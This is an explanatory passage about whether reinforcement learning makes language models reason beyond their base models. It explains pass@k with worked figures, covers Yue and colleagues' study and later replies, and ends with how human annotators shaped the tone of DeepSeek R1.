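An initial accuracy of 15.6% could mean that the base model solved a few of the problems every time, or that it solved most of them occasionally. In the second case, reinforcement learning might only have made existing solutions more reliable. To tell these cases apart, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

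$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has a $p = 0.01$ chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k = 256$ attempts is $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or about 92%. A model that fails a problem on almost every attempt may therefore still be able to solve it.

Suppose that a base model solves one problem in 20% of its attempts and another in 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 95% of attempts and the second never. These are the averages for the two problems:

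| Attempts | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 47.5% |
| 16 | 56% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models from Alibaba and Meta, with 7 to 32 billion weights, before and after training with verifiable rewards. In mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures, the trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of science and mathematics questions, the original 32-billion-weight model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

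The researchers also followed a model during training. Its accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell. Six training methods gave similar results. On the AIME, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. For two of the problems, the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probabilities as the more likely of its own solutions.

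A model given hundreds of attempts may find a correct answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the hardest problems that each model had solved. On the AIME, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of six such problems, and the trained model for four of six. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a guessed program is very unlikely to pass a set of software tests. The hand check covers few problems, but together with the programming results it makes guessing a poor explanation for the whole effect.

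By contrast, a small DeepSeek model distilled from R1 (trained on R1's solutions) did better than its base model, however many attempts each was given. The researchers conclude that a stronger teacher can give a student ways of reasoning it lacked, but that reinforcement learning as then practised could not.

### Replies and newer results

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied in 2025 that such experiments had stopped too early. In their study, ProRL, they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for over 2,000 steps, on logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. Afterwards it could solve some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed in every attempt. On some mathematics tests, though, it had the same problem at large $k$ that Yue and colleagues had reported. The starting model had also been distilled from R1, so the study shows that reinforcement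 learning can add abilities to a distilled model but is weaker evidence about base models.

Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected to the measure and counted an attempt as correct only if a model judge also accepted the working. By this count, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems, even with many attempts. This result and the hand check by Yue and colleagues measure different things, so both can hold even though they seem to conflict. A base model may have one valid solution among a thousand attempts and still get most of its correct answers by faulty reasoning.

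*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) presents theory and experiments to show that a model can gain a new ability by becoming more reliable at smaller tasks. The model practises small tasks it sometimes solves, then combines them into solutions that its base model didn't produce. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. If a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time before training, it solves the whole problem about once in ten billion attempts, which in practice means never. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it solves the whole problem about 35% of the time.

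This works only if the problems are of the right difficulty for the model. If the model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success about 15% of the time. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, only about one group in 60,000 contains one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the standard method rarely gets beyond the base model because the problems that most require new reasoning provide no reward to learn from. It proposes a curriculum of training problems chosen to prepare the model for harder ones.

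The evidence supports Yue and colleagues about the kind of training they tested. Short training on ordinary mathematics problems mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already find, though it loses some rarer ones. The evidence doesn't support a general limit, because longer training and better-chosen problems seem to extend what some models can do, though much of this work uses small models.

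It is unclear how the largest commercial models compare with their base models at large $k$. They are trained for much longer, and their developers don't release the base models for outsiders to test. Original proofs show that such a model can reach solutions nobody had written, but outsiders can't tell how many attempts its base model would have needed.

### Who wrote the answer

Suppose a model trained in this way receives the problem about $n^4 + 289$ and replies with a page of working and the number 12. People wrote the problem and the answer key, and the model was pretrained on many explanations by textbook authors of how to factor a difference of two squares. But the working itself may not match any text a person wrote. The model produces it because training rewarded similar solutions that led to correct results.

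Tests for programming problems can also draw on work by both models and people. For part of R1's data, DeepSeek had a model write programs that generated test cases, then checked the test cases against programs that people had submitted to competition websites. A test case was faulty if it rejected a correct submission, and the best test cases exposed mistakes in incorrect submissions.

The most directly human part of R1's answers may be their tone. Before training R1, DeepSeek had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A model then rewrote more of it, and people checked the results. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns, but R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, although this slightly lowered its performance. Guo and colleagues say that R1's lifelike style mainly reflects the company's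 design choices, and warn that it may lead users to trust the model too much. R1 probably imitates its annotators more closely when it opens a solution with "Hmm, okay, let me break this down" than in the algebra that follows.
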